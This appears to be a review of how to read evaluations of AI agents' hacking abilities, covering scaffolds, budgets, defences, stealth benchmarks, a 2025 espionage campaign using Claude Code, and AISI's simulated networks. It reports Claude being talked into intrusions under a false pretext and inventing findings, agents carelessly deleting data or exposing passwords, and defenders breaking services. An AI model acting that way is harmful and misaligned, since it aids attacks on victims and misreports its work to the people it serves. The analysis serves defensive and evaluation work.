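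Conde and colleagues tried the protocol on three deliberately vulnerable web applications with a combined 108 listed flaws. They tested two specialised penetration-testing systems, Strix and PentAGI, with four models each, and Claude Code with one. No combination found every known flaw in a single run. One application came from a set of hacking puzzles that testers normally score by whether the agent captures a single flag, but the experts listed 20 flaws in it. An agent could capture the flag while missing nearly all the other flaws, or find several real flaws without capturing it.

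Repeated runs helped some agents much more than others. Over three runs combined, Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found nearly twice as many of the known flaws as it did in an average single run, and its reports remained fairly accurate. PentAGI with the same model accumulated so many false alarms that its combined score fell below its single-run average on a measure that favours accuracy.

A missed flaw matters more to a company that wants to fix all its weaknesses than to an intruder who needs only one way in. False alarms waste time for both. The results may also overstate the agents' ability, because the applications are public and their code repositories describe many of the flaws, so the models could have memorized some. No agent attempted the same targets with a narrow goal, so the trial doesn't show how much harder the open-ended goal made the work.

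Shi and colleagues also removed the target from their test and let five models look for bugs in 11 programs, with 12 hours for each program. Together the models found 13 distinct bugs that people then confirmed. A preview version of Qwen3.8-Max found seven of them, while Qwen3.7-Max, which had solved 30% of the fixed tasks with the signal, found none. The bugs include ordinary malfunctions, so the count doesn't measure how many an attacker could use. Qwen3.7-Max's results show that a model can be reasonably good at reaching a set target and still find nothing when it has to choose its own.

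### Scaffolds

The last two columns of the table above compare the same models in different scaffolds. Kimi-K2.6 solved 35% of the tasks in Claude Code and less than 4% in Terminus 2. Even in Kimi Code, its developer's own scaffold, it solved only 16.7%. The Terminus 2 result alone would make the model look almost incapable of the work.

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues ran one model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. The model solved 15 tasks in each of the two best scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and seven in the worst. The runs cost $5,122 with Claude Code and $1,713 with Codex. When four of the scaffolds worked in parallel, they solved 19 tasks if they shared their findings and 17 if they didn't.

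A difference of two tasks is too small to establish that sharing helps. The worst scaffold also had a limit of $10 and 100 turns per task, so part of the apparent effect of the scaffold may come from that limit. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, and they tested the company's own model. They chose a model below the frontier because a stronger one would have narrowed the differences between scaffolds.

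Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built three agents of increasing complexity for 30 web-hacking puzzles. The simplest was a single agent, and the most complex had separate parts for planning, acting and checking. With GPT-5, each agent solved 19 puzzles at least once in three runs. Replacing GPT-5 with the older GPT-4.1 in the simplest agent cut the total to nine, so the model mattered much more than the design. Claude Code, which nobody had adapted for hacking, also solved 19 with Claude Opus 4.5.

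Studies of programming agents also disagree about how much the scaffold matters. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that changing the scaffold changed a model's success rate by at most eight percentage points, but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by up to a factor of 40. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a larger difference in success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

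A likely explanation is that any competent scaffold lets a strong model show most of its ability, while one that suits the model poorly can hide nearly all of it. In *Cybench*, a more flexible terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. *Cochise* suggests that specialised hacking scaffolds may become unnecessary as models learn to organise long tasks themselves. Claude Code's result in Bouchari and colleagues' test gives this idea some support.

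A laboratory's use of a private scaffold is a fairly weak reason to dismiss its result as irrelevant to real threats. Attackers can use the same general-purpose coding agents as everyone else, and a group with some programming skill can build its own scaffold.

### Budgets

Until late 2025, stopping an agent early rarely affected test results much, because most models soon got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests by AISI and Irregular in which recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain required more tokens than the last.

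AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon on hacking puzzles from about two hours to 14. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher limit, because newer models gained more from it. Even 50 million tokens may be too few, since McFadyen and colleagues report that all ten models tested on AISI's puzzles were still improving at that limit.

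Criminals can easily afford these budgets. A run of up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run. AISI and Irregular recommend reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all the runs divided by the number that succeed. For example, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time would do poorly on a leaderboard, but at $10 per run each success would cost $200, a small expense for a ransomware gang.

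Cost per success leaves out the risk of discovery. An attacker searching for flaws in a copy of a program can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing, but a thousand attempts to log in to a company's network may well raise an alarm. A large budget is therefore most realistic for work the attacker can do in private.

Running several copies of an agent at once saves time but not tokens. Anthropic attributed Claude's speed in a hacking competition against people partly to several copies working on different challenges at the same time. The competition therefore didn't fairly compare one agent with one person, but an attacker could also run several copies, probably more easily than hiring more hackers.

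### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes real attackers who combined most of these kinds of help. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

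The group had built its own scaffold, which divided each attack into smaller jobs for several copies of Claude. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic detected the activity because it went on for so long, but by then the group had broken into some of its targets.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its value to the spies. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing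 its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the human review took five to 20 minutes.

Claude also made mistakes that the operators had to catch. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

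Security researchers criticised the report for offering little evidence and for exaggerating how new the campaign was. The first criticism is largely fair. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, the traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders in their own networks, so outsiders can't check the attribution, the number of intrusions or the division of labour. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect the victims, but it also sells AI models for cyber defence, a use the report recommends. However, the report admits that Claude invented results, which would be surprising from a company trying only to advertise its product.

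The figure of 80 to 90% is especially hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the speed and volume of requests and from patterns of activity, but didn't define a unit of tactical work. An agent that tests a thousand passwords performs many more actions than the person who decides whose network to attack, yet the attack may depend more on the person's decision. It is also unclear whether the human share includes building the scaffold.

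The critics and Anthropic disagree less about novelty than it may seem. Anthropic itself says that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools and that its custom work went mainly into connecting them. The use of old methods is a good objection to any claim that the AI invented new kinds of attack, but a weaker one to the claim that it saved a great deal of labour, which benefits a spy agency whether or not the methods are new.

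### Autonomy and uplift

Human help weakens the claim that an AI can attack on its own. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but people approved every important step. Nobody knows how far Claude would have got without operators to choose its targets and discard its false findings. It might have wasted days on credentials that didn't work, or attracted attention by trying them.

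The same help can strengthen a claim about uplift, because real attackers have no reason to leave their tools unattended. A test in which a competent person checks the agent's work every few hours is more like the espionage campaign than a fully autonomous test is. An agent that fails on its own because it follows one false lead might succeed with ten minutes of advice, so autonomous tests can underestimate what a human team could do with it.

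If people now supply only 10 to 20% of the effort an attack requires, as Anthropic estimates, the same team could run roughly five to ten times as many attacks. This assumes that the total effort per attack hasn't changed and that the human share includes time spent checking for errors. The remaining human work still limits the number of attacks, and full autonomy would remove that limit. Whether an agent needs help therefore matters even to someone interested only in uplift.

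It also matters whether a person only approves a step the agent proposed or suggests the idea that makes the attack work. A novice couldn't have supplied that idea, and an expert who did might have succeeded without the AI. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out similar campaigns, but its evidence comes from a well-resourced group skilled enough to build its own scaffold. Anthropic also doesn't compare the campaign with what the group could have done using its usual methods, so how much the AI helped even these attackers is unknown.

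### The best of many runs

An agent's results can vary greatly from one run to the next, so publishing only the best run can make an unreliable agent look dependable, even if the report of that run is accurate. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* in each independent run, its chance of at least one success in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time therefore has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs.

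Headlines often leave out the number of runs. *How good is Mythos?* explains that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to "complete" one of AISI's ranges by finishing all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. Bouchari and colleagues give enough detail to show what a best-run score can leave out, and the table shows their results for the three agents that used GPT-5.

| Agent | Puzzles solved at least once | Puzzles solved in all three runs | Successful runs out of 90 |
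|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 19 | 12 | 45 |
| Acting and checking | 19 | 14 | 50 |
| Planning, acting and checking | 19 | 16 | 53 |

The agents are equally good by the first measure, as each solved 63% of the puzzles, but their success rates per run were 50%, 56% and 59%. Claude Code's score of 19 is also less comparable than it looks, because it had only one run per puzzle and might well have solved more with three.

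Selection can also happen before the published runs begin. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues created one of their scaffolds by having a language model rewrite it repeatedly, keeping a new version only if it scored better on a set of Cybench tasks. This is a reasonable way to develop software, but a scaffold tuned to one benchmark may do worse on other targets. Testers who try 20 prompts and publish only the best result create the same problem, and they usually leave no record of the selection.

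To interpret a success, readers need the number of runs, including abandoned ones, and how many succeeded. They also need the token, time and cost limits, the model and scaffold, and a list of each time a person stepped in and what they contributed. Conde and colleagues recommend reporting the average and spread across runs as well as the combined findings, since the average shows what to expect from one attempt and the combined findings show what a user could collect over repeated runs. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign gives the approximate number of targets and the "handful" of successes, but not how many times the group tried each target or how often the operators overruled Claude.

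## How realistic the defence is

Defenders can make an attack harder in several ways, and a test that includes one may leave out the others, so it helps to divide a defence into four layers.

| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Removes weaknesses and limits what an attacker gains from any that remain | Installing patches and replacing factory passwords |
| Automated security tools | Block or flag suspicious activity without waiting for a person | A filter that rejects hostile requests to a website |
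| Monitoring with consequences | Makes an alert cost the attacker something | An alert that leads to the loss of a stolen account |
| Active defenders | Investigate and respond while the attack is happening | Staff who trace an intruder and shut them out |

These layers can exist separately. A network can be fully patched with nobody reading its alerts, or have an alert security team but machines that are years out of date. Either could be called "defended", so the word means little by itself. The network in AISI's Zero Energy test had stronger security controls than an earlier range but no security team. In the ARTEMIS study, a trial of agents on a university's live network, staff were present but let flagged actions go ahead.

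A network's size, users, cloud services and old equipment are separate from its defences, and each can make the network easier or harder to attack.

### Switching software protections on and off

Modern software has protections that make unfixed flaws harder to exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) measures how much these protections hinder AI agents. The benchmark contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the agent gets a description and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write a working exploit.

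The researchers ran all 898 tasks with the protections off. They then switched the protections on and repeated only the tasks each agent had solved. The table shows the three strongest models' successes before and after.

| Model | Ordinary programs | Browser | Linux core | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
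| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The four other models each solved between 4 and 15 tasks without the protections and none with them. The protections stopped most attacks by every model, but a smaller share of the strongest model's. They also widened the gap between the top two models, with Mythos Preview going from about 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 to more than twice as many. A test on unprotected software can make two models look more alike than they would on the protected software people use.

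Part of the drop may be chance, because an agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time under the same conditions. In a separate run with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview had 127 successes after two hours, compared with 157 in the main run. A difference of 30 is noticeable, but much too small to explain a fall to 45.

The lower totals also leave out some attacks that might have worked, because Wang and colleagues repeated only the successful tasks with the protections on. An agent that failed a task without protections might have solved it on a second try, even with them on. More importantly, the researchers counted a success only if the agent exploited the flaw it had been given. GPT-5.5 gained forbidden access in 210 of the unprotected tasks, but it used a different flaw in 90 of them, so the researchers didn't repeat those 90. Counting only the given flaw makes sense for measuring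 how dangerous that flaw is, but an attacker could use any flaw that worked.

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests models on real products with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled Easy, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the seven labelled Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% of the challenges in each of the first three groups. The labels are Irregular's predictions of how difficult each challenge would be. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide.

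Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but this finding may be based mainly on the seven Elite challenges. If so, it describes the results fairly but is weak evidence of a limit on what AI agents can do. An agent with a one-in-three chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

Hardening also involves more than protecting against software flaws. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an agent took over 11 machines on a simulated company network without exploiting any software flaws. It used unchanged factory passwords, reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools, so installing every available patch would not have stopped it. A report that calls its target "fully patched" therefore describes only part of the hardening.

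### Tools, alerts and consequences

Published tests of automated security tools are scarcer, and their results are mixed. In PACEbench, none of the seven models got past the protective filters in front of some machines, but those models are now old. AISI tested an agent on a copy of its research platform that had the same detection systems as the real one. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agent's activity, but AISI also had a more advanced monitoring system, so this result covers only one product. An agent working from a legitimate account may also look much like a researcher doing ordinary work.

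An alert hinders an attacker only if a person or an automated system responds to it. Testers can easily imitate a response by ending the run as soon as the agent sets off a serious alarm. This would overstate most real defences, because security staff deal with many false alarms and may take hours or days to investigate a real one. The opposite rule, used in AISI's earlier ranges, is to let the agent carry on, which assumes that nobody will ever respond. It would be fairer to report the result under both rules, along with how many alerts the agent caused and when.

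### Networks with and without AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, tested active defence by running the same networks with and without AI defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every comparison. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

The simpler experiments used two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, and each session lasted 60 minutes. The researchers tried three arrangements of defenders. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

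| Defence | Small network (6 flags) | Large network (30 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One defender, on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender with full control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

The two defender models achieved almost identical results. Protecting a single machine did little on the large network because the network's ten web servers all had the same flaw, so the attacker could use any of the others. A single defender with full control ("root access") of every machine did as well as 30 separate ones, and cost as little as $1.31 to run.

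The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the researchers scored the defence only by the flags it protected. On the large network, the successful defenders blocked so much traffic that they made every server unreachable, and they lost no points for it. In a real company, that would keep an intruder out but also cut off customers and staff.

The other experiments used two larger, private exercises from Cyber Ranges, a firm that supplies training networks to armed forces and companies. One imitated a technology company, and the other was a military intelligence scenario that imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency.

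| Network | Defender | Duration | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Military | None, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 |
| Military | None, all sessions | about 48 h | 16 |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
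| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

The paper's headline result is that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% appears to come from the company network, where Opus 4.6 reduced the number of captured machines from 11 to 6. But the range leaves out alias2-mini's failure on the company network and the defenders that protected only one machine, some of which made no difference. Across all the experiments, the defenders' effect ranged from none to stopping the attack completely.

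The most striking result, the fall from 16 captured machines to none on the military network, compares sessions of very different lengths. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to capture all 16. It captured only three in its first session, which lasted about as long as the session against the defender alias2-mini. Three versus none is therefore the fairer comparison for alias2-mini, but it is still rough because the researchers were also trying out different versions of the attacking agent in the undefended sessions.

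Alias2-mini probably did little to protect the military network. It put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the ones it was meant to protect, and watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, which were there from the start, kept the attacker out, but a reader who saw only the score would credit Alias2-mini.

The evidence for Opus 4.6 is better. The model detected the attack on the military network after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker tried and failed to get back in for the next six hours, until the researchers ended the session. This is a good example of an active defender stopping an attack already under way, though the attacker had not yet captured anything.

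On the company network, Opus 4.6 changed many passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system unchanged. The attacker got into that system, found a new administrator password in its records and used it to take control. The defence still roughly tripled the time the attacker needed. That delay is stronger evidence of the defence's effect than the smaller number of captured machines, because the attacker also captured only six machines in one undefended session, when some workstations crashed.

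Alias2-mini noticed the attacker on the company network after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. Alias2-mini also removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had missed. But it never changed the passwords the attacker was using, and after four hours it accidentally locked itself out. The attacker captured as many machines as it had in the undefended session where it did better. Fast detection didn't help here because the response didn't block the attacker's route.

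The design of these larger exercises favoured the defenders. They had a map of the network, administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring tools, and they started work 30 minutes before the attacker. Real security teams also know their own networks better than outsiders do, but they don't get 30 minutes' warning of an attack. That warning made the exercises similar to an overt penetration test.

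The results also come from few runs, apparently one for most combinations of network and defender, although the agents behave differently each time. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells security AI and made alias2-mini, and the others work for Cyber Ranges. They report the small model's failure clearly in the body of the paper, but the abstract mentions only its successes, including that it detected the attacker "10× faster" on the company network. It was about six times faster according to the paper's own approximate times, 20 minutes and two hours.

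The researchers argue that ranges with AI defenders won't saturate, because better models will improve both attack and defence. These ranges will probably stay informative for longer than undefended ones, but the two sides may not improve equally. Scores against a changing opponent are also harder to compare over time. If an attacker's success rate falls from one year to the next, the defender may have improved.

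### Competitions between agents

In an attack-and-defence competition, each team protects its own machine while attacking the other team's identical one. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches between teams of AI agents. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full control of its machine, while the attacker knew only its target's address. Matches lasted 15 minutes.

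How well the defenders did depended on what counted as a successful defence. The table gives the percentages for all 46 teams.

| Outcome | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| The attacker broke into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| The defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| It fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| It also kept the other team out | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers by the loosest standard. That advantage disappeared once defenders also had to keep their services running, because their repairs often broke something, for example by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. The same requirement would have changed the scores in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, where making every server unreachable counted as a perfect defence.

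Balassone and colleagues treat the results as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers. The study shows that whether attackers do better depends on how one defines success, but it has too few results to show that the two sides are equal. When services had to stay up, the difference between attackers and defenders could plausibly have been anything from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The comparison is also uneven, because fixing one flaw and breaking into a machine are different tasks of unknown difficulty. A defender could meet the strictest standard simply because its opponent was incompetent.

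Fifteen minutes is also very short for an attack with several stages. Captured flags decided only three of the 23 matches, and 12 were draws. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Several researchers work for Alias Robotics, whose software the agents used. The matches provide little evidence about current models, but they established a useful rule for later tests, that a defence should lose points for breaking what it protects.

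In March 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in a regional competition in which college teams defend a network against human attackers for 16 hours over two days. Claude placed sixth of nine, a respectable result for a model of that period. Unlike matches between copies of one model, the competition allows a comparison with people doing the same job.

### Size, users and old systems

Adding realistic surroundings to a test can help the attacker as well as the defender. On the military network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker sent 21 deceptive emails, which failed partly because the network had no simulated employees to open them. In a real organisation, somebody might have opened one. Real users also create a steady flow of ordinary activity, which makes an intruder harder to spot, although an observant employee may report something that the security tools missed.

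Network size can also make an attack harder or easier. In the same study's hour-long undefended tests, the attacker captured every flag on the four smaller networks but only some on the larger ones, for a total of 67 out of 164. A large network takes longer to explore, and an agent can waste much of its budget on machines that don't help it. But an attacker needs only one unchanged password, and a large network has more places where somebody may have forgotten to change one.

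Old systems are often easier to break into because nobody has patched them, and security tools may not run on them. They may also crash under attack, which could end the attack early or alert the owner. Cloud providers can install patches for a small company, but a single stolen account may then give an attacker access to many services. An agent that does well on a simulated network without these features could therefore do better or worse on a real one, and only a test that includes them can show which.

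### Whether an agent is noisy

Defenders can respond only to attacks they notice, so it matters how easily agents are detected. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 100% on simulated network attacks. The evasion score is based on only some of the 22 challenges in a set, and it isn't the probability of staying hidden during a real attack. If an attacker had a 52% chance of avoiding notice at each of three independent points, it would get past all three only about 14% of the time.

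*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tests whether agents behave discreetly without being told to. Its 14 tasks are based on mistakes that agents made in real security work, such as deleting the target's data to prove they had access or exposing a password they had found. Agents could solve each task carefully or carelessly. Eight models received a prompt that didn't mention stealth, and three AI judges reviewed everything each agent had done.

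The agents solved the task without a serious lapse in 43.8% of 771 runs, solved it carelessly in 24.5%, and failed to solve it in the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of careful successes, at 53.8%. Two weaker models were rarely careless, but mainly because they solved fewer tasks. The results also depended heavily on the task. Every model handled one task carefully in every run, while no model had a careful success on four others.

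The benchmark has no defenders or working alarms, so these figures measure what the judges flagged, not what a security team would have caught. Some lapses, such as changing a real user's account, matter at least as much for the harm they do to the client as for the attention they attract. Dawson and Wood had no human experts check the verdicts, and all three judges were models that were also being tested. The judges agreed with one another about 90% of the time or more, but they could all be wrong in the same way about what gets noticed.

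A test that doesn't tell an agent to avoid detection can show that the agent is usually noisy, but not that it can't be quiet. The neutral prompt imitates an inexperienced criminal fairly well, since such a person might give the agent only a target and a goal. But on a range without alarms, the agent gains nothing by being careful, and a short time limit favours speed. Human testers also make little effort to hide in an overt test, and nobody takes this as a sign that they can't.

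The attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is a better test of ability because its instructions told it to avoid notice, but it was still noisy. It made 6,192 attempts to guess passwords on the company network, and its activity on the military network set off 4,157 alerts in about half an hour. The researchers concede that this probably makes their defenders look better at detection than they are. A simple instruction wasn't enough to keep Opus 4.6 from being noisy in that scaffold, but newer models may follow the same instruction better.

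None of these studies ran the same agent on the same monitored network with and without an instruction to be stealthy, which would be the most direct way to test whether the instruction makes the agent harder to detect. Until one does, an agent's noisiness in a test that never mentioned stealth should give defenders little reassurance, because an attacker can easily add the instruction.

### How long real intruders go unnoticed

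Real organisations often take much longer to notice an intruder than the AI defenders did. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that the median intrusion the company investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The table shows how the organisations first learned of the intrusions.

| First to notice or reveal it | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
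| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| Someone outside, such as a security firm or the police | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

The share of intrusions that organisations detected themselves had risen from 43% in 2024, so the longer median stay doesn't necessarily mean that defenders got worse. Mandiant attributes the increase in the median largely to more long-running espionage and North Korean IT worker cases. In cases involving one particular backdoor, intruders stayed for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so they could no longer find out how such an intruder had got in.

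Ransomware gangs have to contact their victims to get paid, and they often do so after the damage is done. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Many of these organisations presumably had security tools, but either the tools raised no alert or nobody noticed one in time.

These figures suggest that an agent able to take over a network in 4 to 12 hours would often finish before anyone responded. But they come from investigations of mostly human attackers, some of whom took great care to stay hidden. A noisy agent might be caught much sooner. The sample also includes only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant investigated. Including intruders whom a security team removed quickly without outside help would lower the median, while including those nobody ever found would raise it.

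### Whether undefended tests overstate the danger

Critics of undefended tests argue that such tests leave out the defences that stop real attacks. Experiments partly support this. Ordinary software protections eliminated 71% of Mythos Preview's successful exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's, and a capable AI defender held off an attacker on a network that had eventually been taken over when undefended. It would therefore be a serious exaggeration to report the takeover of an undefended network as evidence that an agent could take over a well-run bank.

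The usual reply is that many victims have weaker defences than a well-run bank. A dental practice or a small manufacturer may have no security staff to read alerts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that unskilled people with AI agents will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Leaving out the active defender makes the test more realistic for targets like these.

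This is a good reply, but people sometimes draw a broader claim from it than it supports. RAND's evidence includes hacking puzzles that people with no expertise can now solve in under an hour with Claude Code, and nobody defends those puzzles either. The puzzles show that novices have gained ability, but not how many real systems are as weak as the puzzles. Mandiant's figures don't supply that number, because they cover organisations that discovered a breach and brought in investigators, and a neglected small business might do neither.

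The reply also doesn't justify removing every layer of defence. A business with no security staff still gets many protections because current software has them on by default. Many businesses have nobody watching the network, but far fewer run modern software with its standard protections switched off. A realistic test of attacks on small firms would therefore leave out the security team but keep the ordinary protections, and would include a few forgotten passwords and overdue updates.

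## A worked example: the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

In 2026 AISI tested frontier models on a series of simulated networks and published enough detail about the conditions for readers to judge what each result supports. The Last Ones is a weakly defended company network that a model first completed in April. Zero Energy is much better protected, but two models beat it in AISI's first tests on it, reported on 1 December. The table compares the two networks on the four conditions.

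| Condition | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Target knowledge | The agent has to explore the network itself, but the designers planted a route through it | The agent has to explore the network itself, and the designers planted no route |
| Prior access | A connection to the network | A connection to the network and no login credentials, but more reach into internal systems than AISI intended |
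| Briefing and help | Explicit direction to attack, with up to 100 million tokens per run | An objective and nothing else, with safeguards off and no human help |
| Defence | Weak, with no defensive tools and no defenders | Hardened, with automated protection but no security team |

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to its complete takeover. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) mentions that the security company helped build it.

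Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's other seven runs must have averaged only about 18, not much better than Opus 4.6, so its advantage came largely from the three complete runs. The steps probably differ in difficulty, so these averages measure progress only roughly.

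The same model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. Its lower success rate on the range isn't surprising, because a long attack can fail at any stage.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. It was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The first statement is a good way to report such a result because it includes the network's size, its weak defences and the starting access.

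A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version may well be better than the original, but these numbers are weak evidence that it is. If two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

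The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the range built around industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. These successes are evidence about attacks on industrial systems, whereas the original version's failure in the office-computing part was not. If an agent has to get through the office part first, the newer version must have succeeded in at least 30% of the runs that reached the industrial part. But Cooling Tower is a simulation, and the result doesn't show what would happen at a plant whose operators can see that something is wrong.

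### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. The network's protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on the machines.

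The agents started on an attacking machine connected to the network. They had to gain administrative control of the research part and prove it by obtaining its main administrator's credential. AISI gave them no plan or hints.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. Its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. All three models tested so far are from OpenAI, but AISI says it intends to test models from other laboratories on the same range.

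Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. This is good evidence that the models did not just repeat a published solution, since nobody had published one for a new network with no planted route. The models presumably still relied on general knowledge from their training, as a human expert would.

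News coverage gave more attention to the fastest run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, about a third of the median time and cost. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent five months building the network, not attacking it, though some reports compared those months with the five-hour run. A useful comparison would be the time skilled people need to break in, which AISI did estimate for The Last Ones.

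AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Since both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, AISI can now use the range to rank them only by speed and cost. AISI also acknowledges that it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

### Which way each caveat cuts

AISI listed many limitations of the result. Some make the models look more dangerous than they would be in a real attack, some make them look less dangerous, and a few could do either.

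The disabled safeguards make the result a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access.

The unintended access makes the models look better at breaking in. AISI had designed the network so that an intruder had to capture outward-facing machines before reaching the protected systems behind them. A configuration error let the agents skip that stage, so AISI describes them as having in effect started from an assumed breach. The access gave them less of an advantage over an attacker who already has a foothold, and they lacked the working account that a typical buyer of stolen access often gets.

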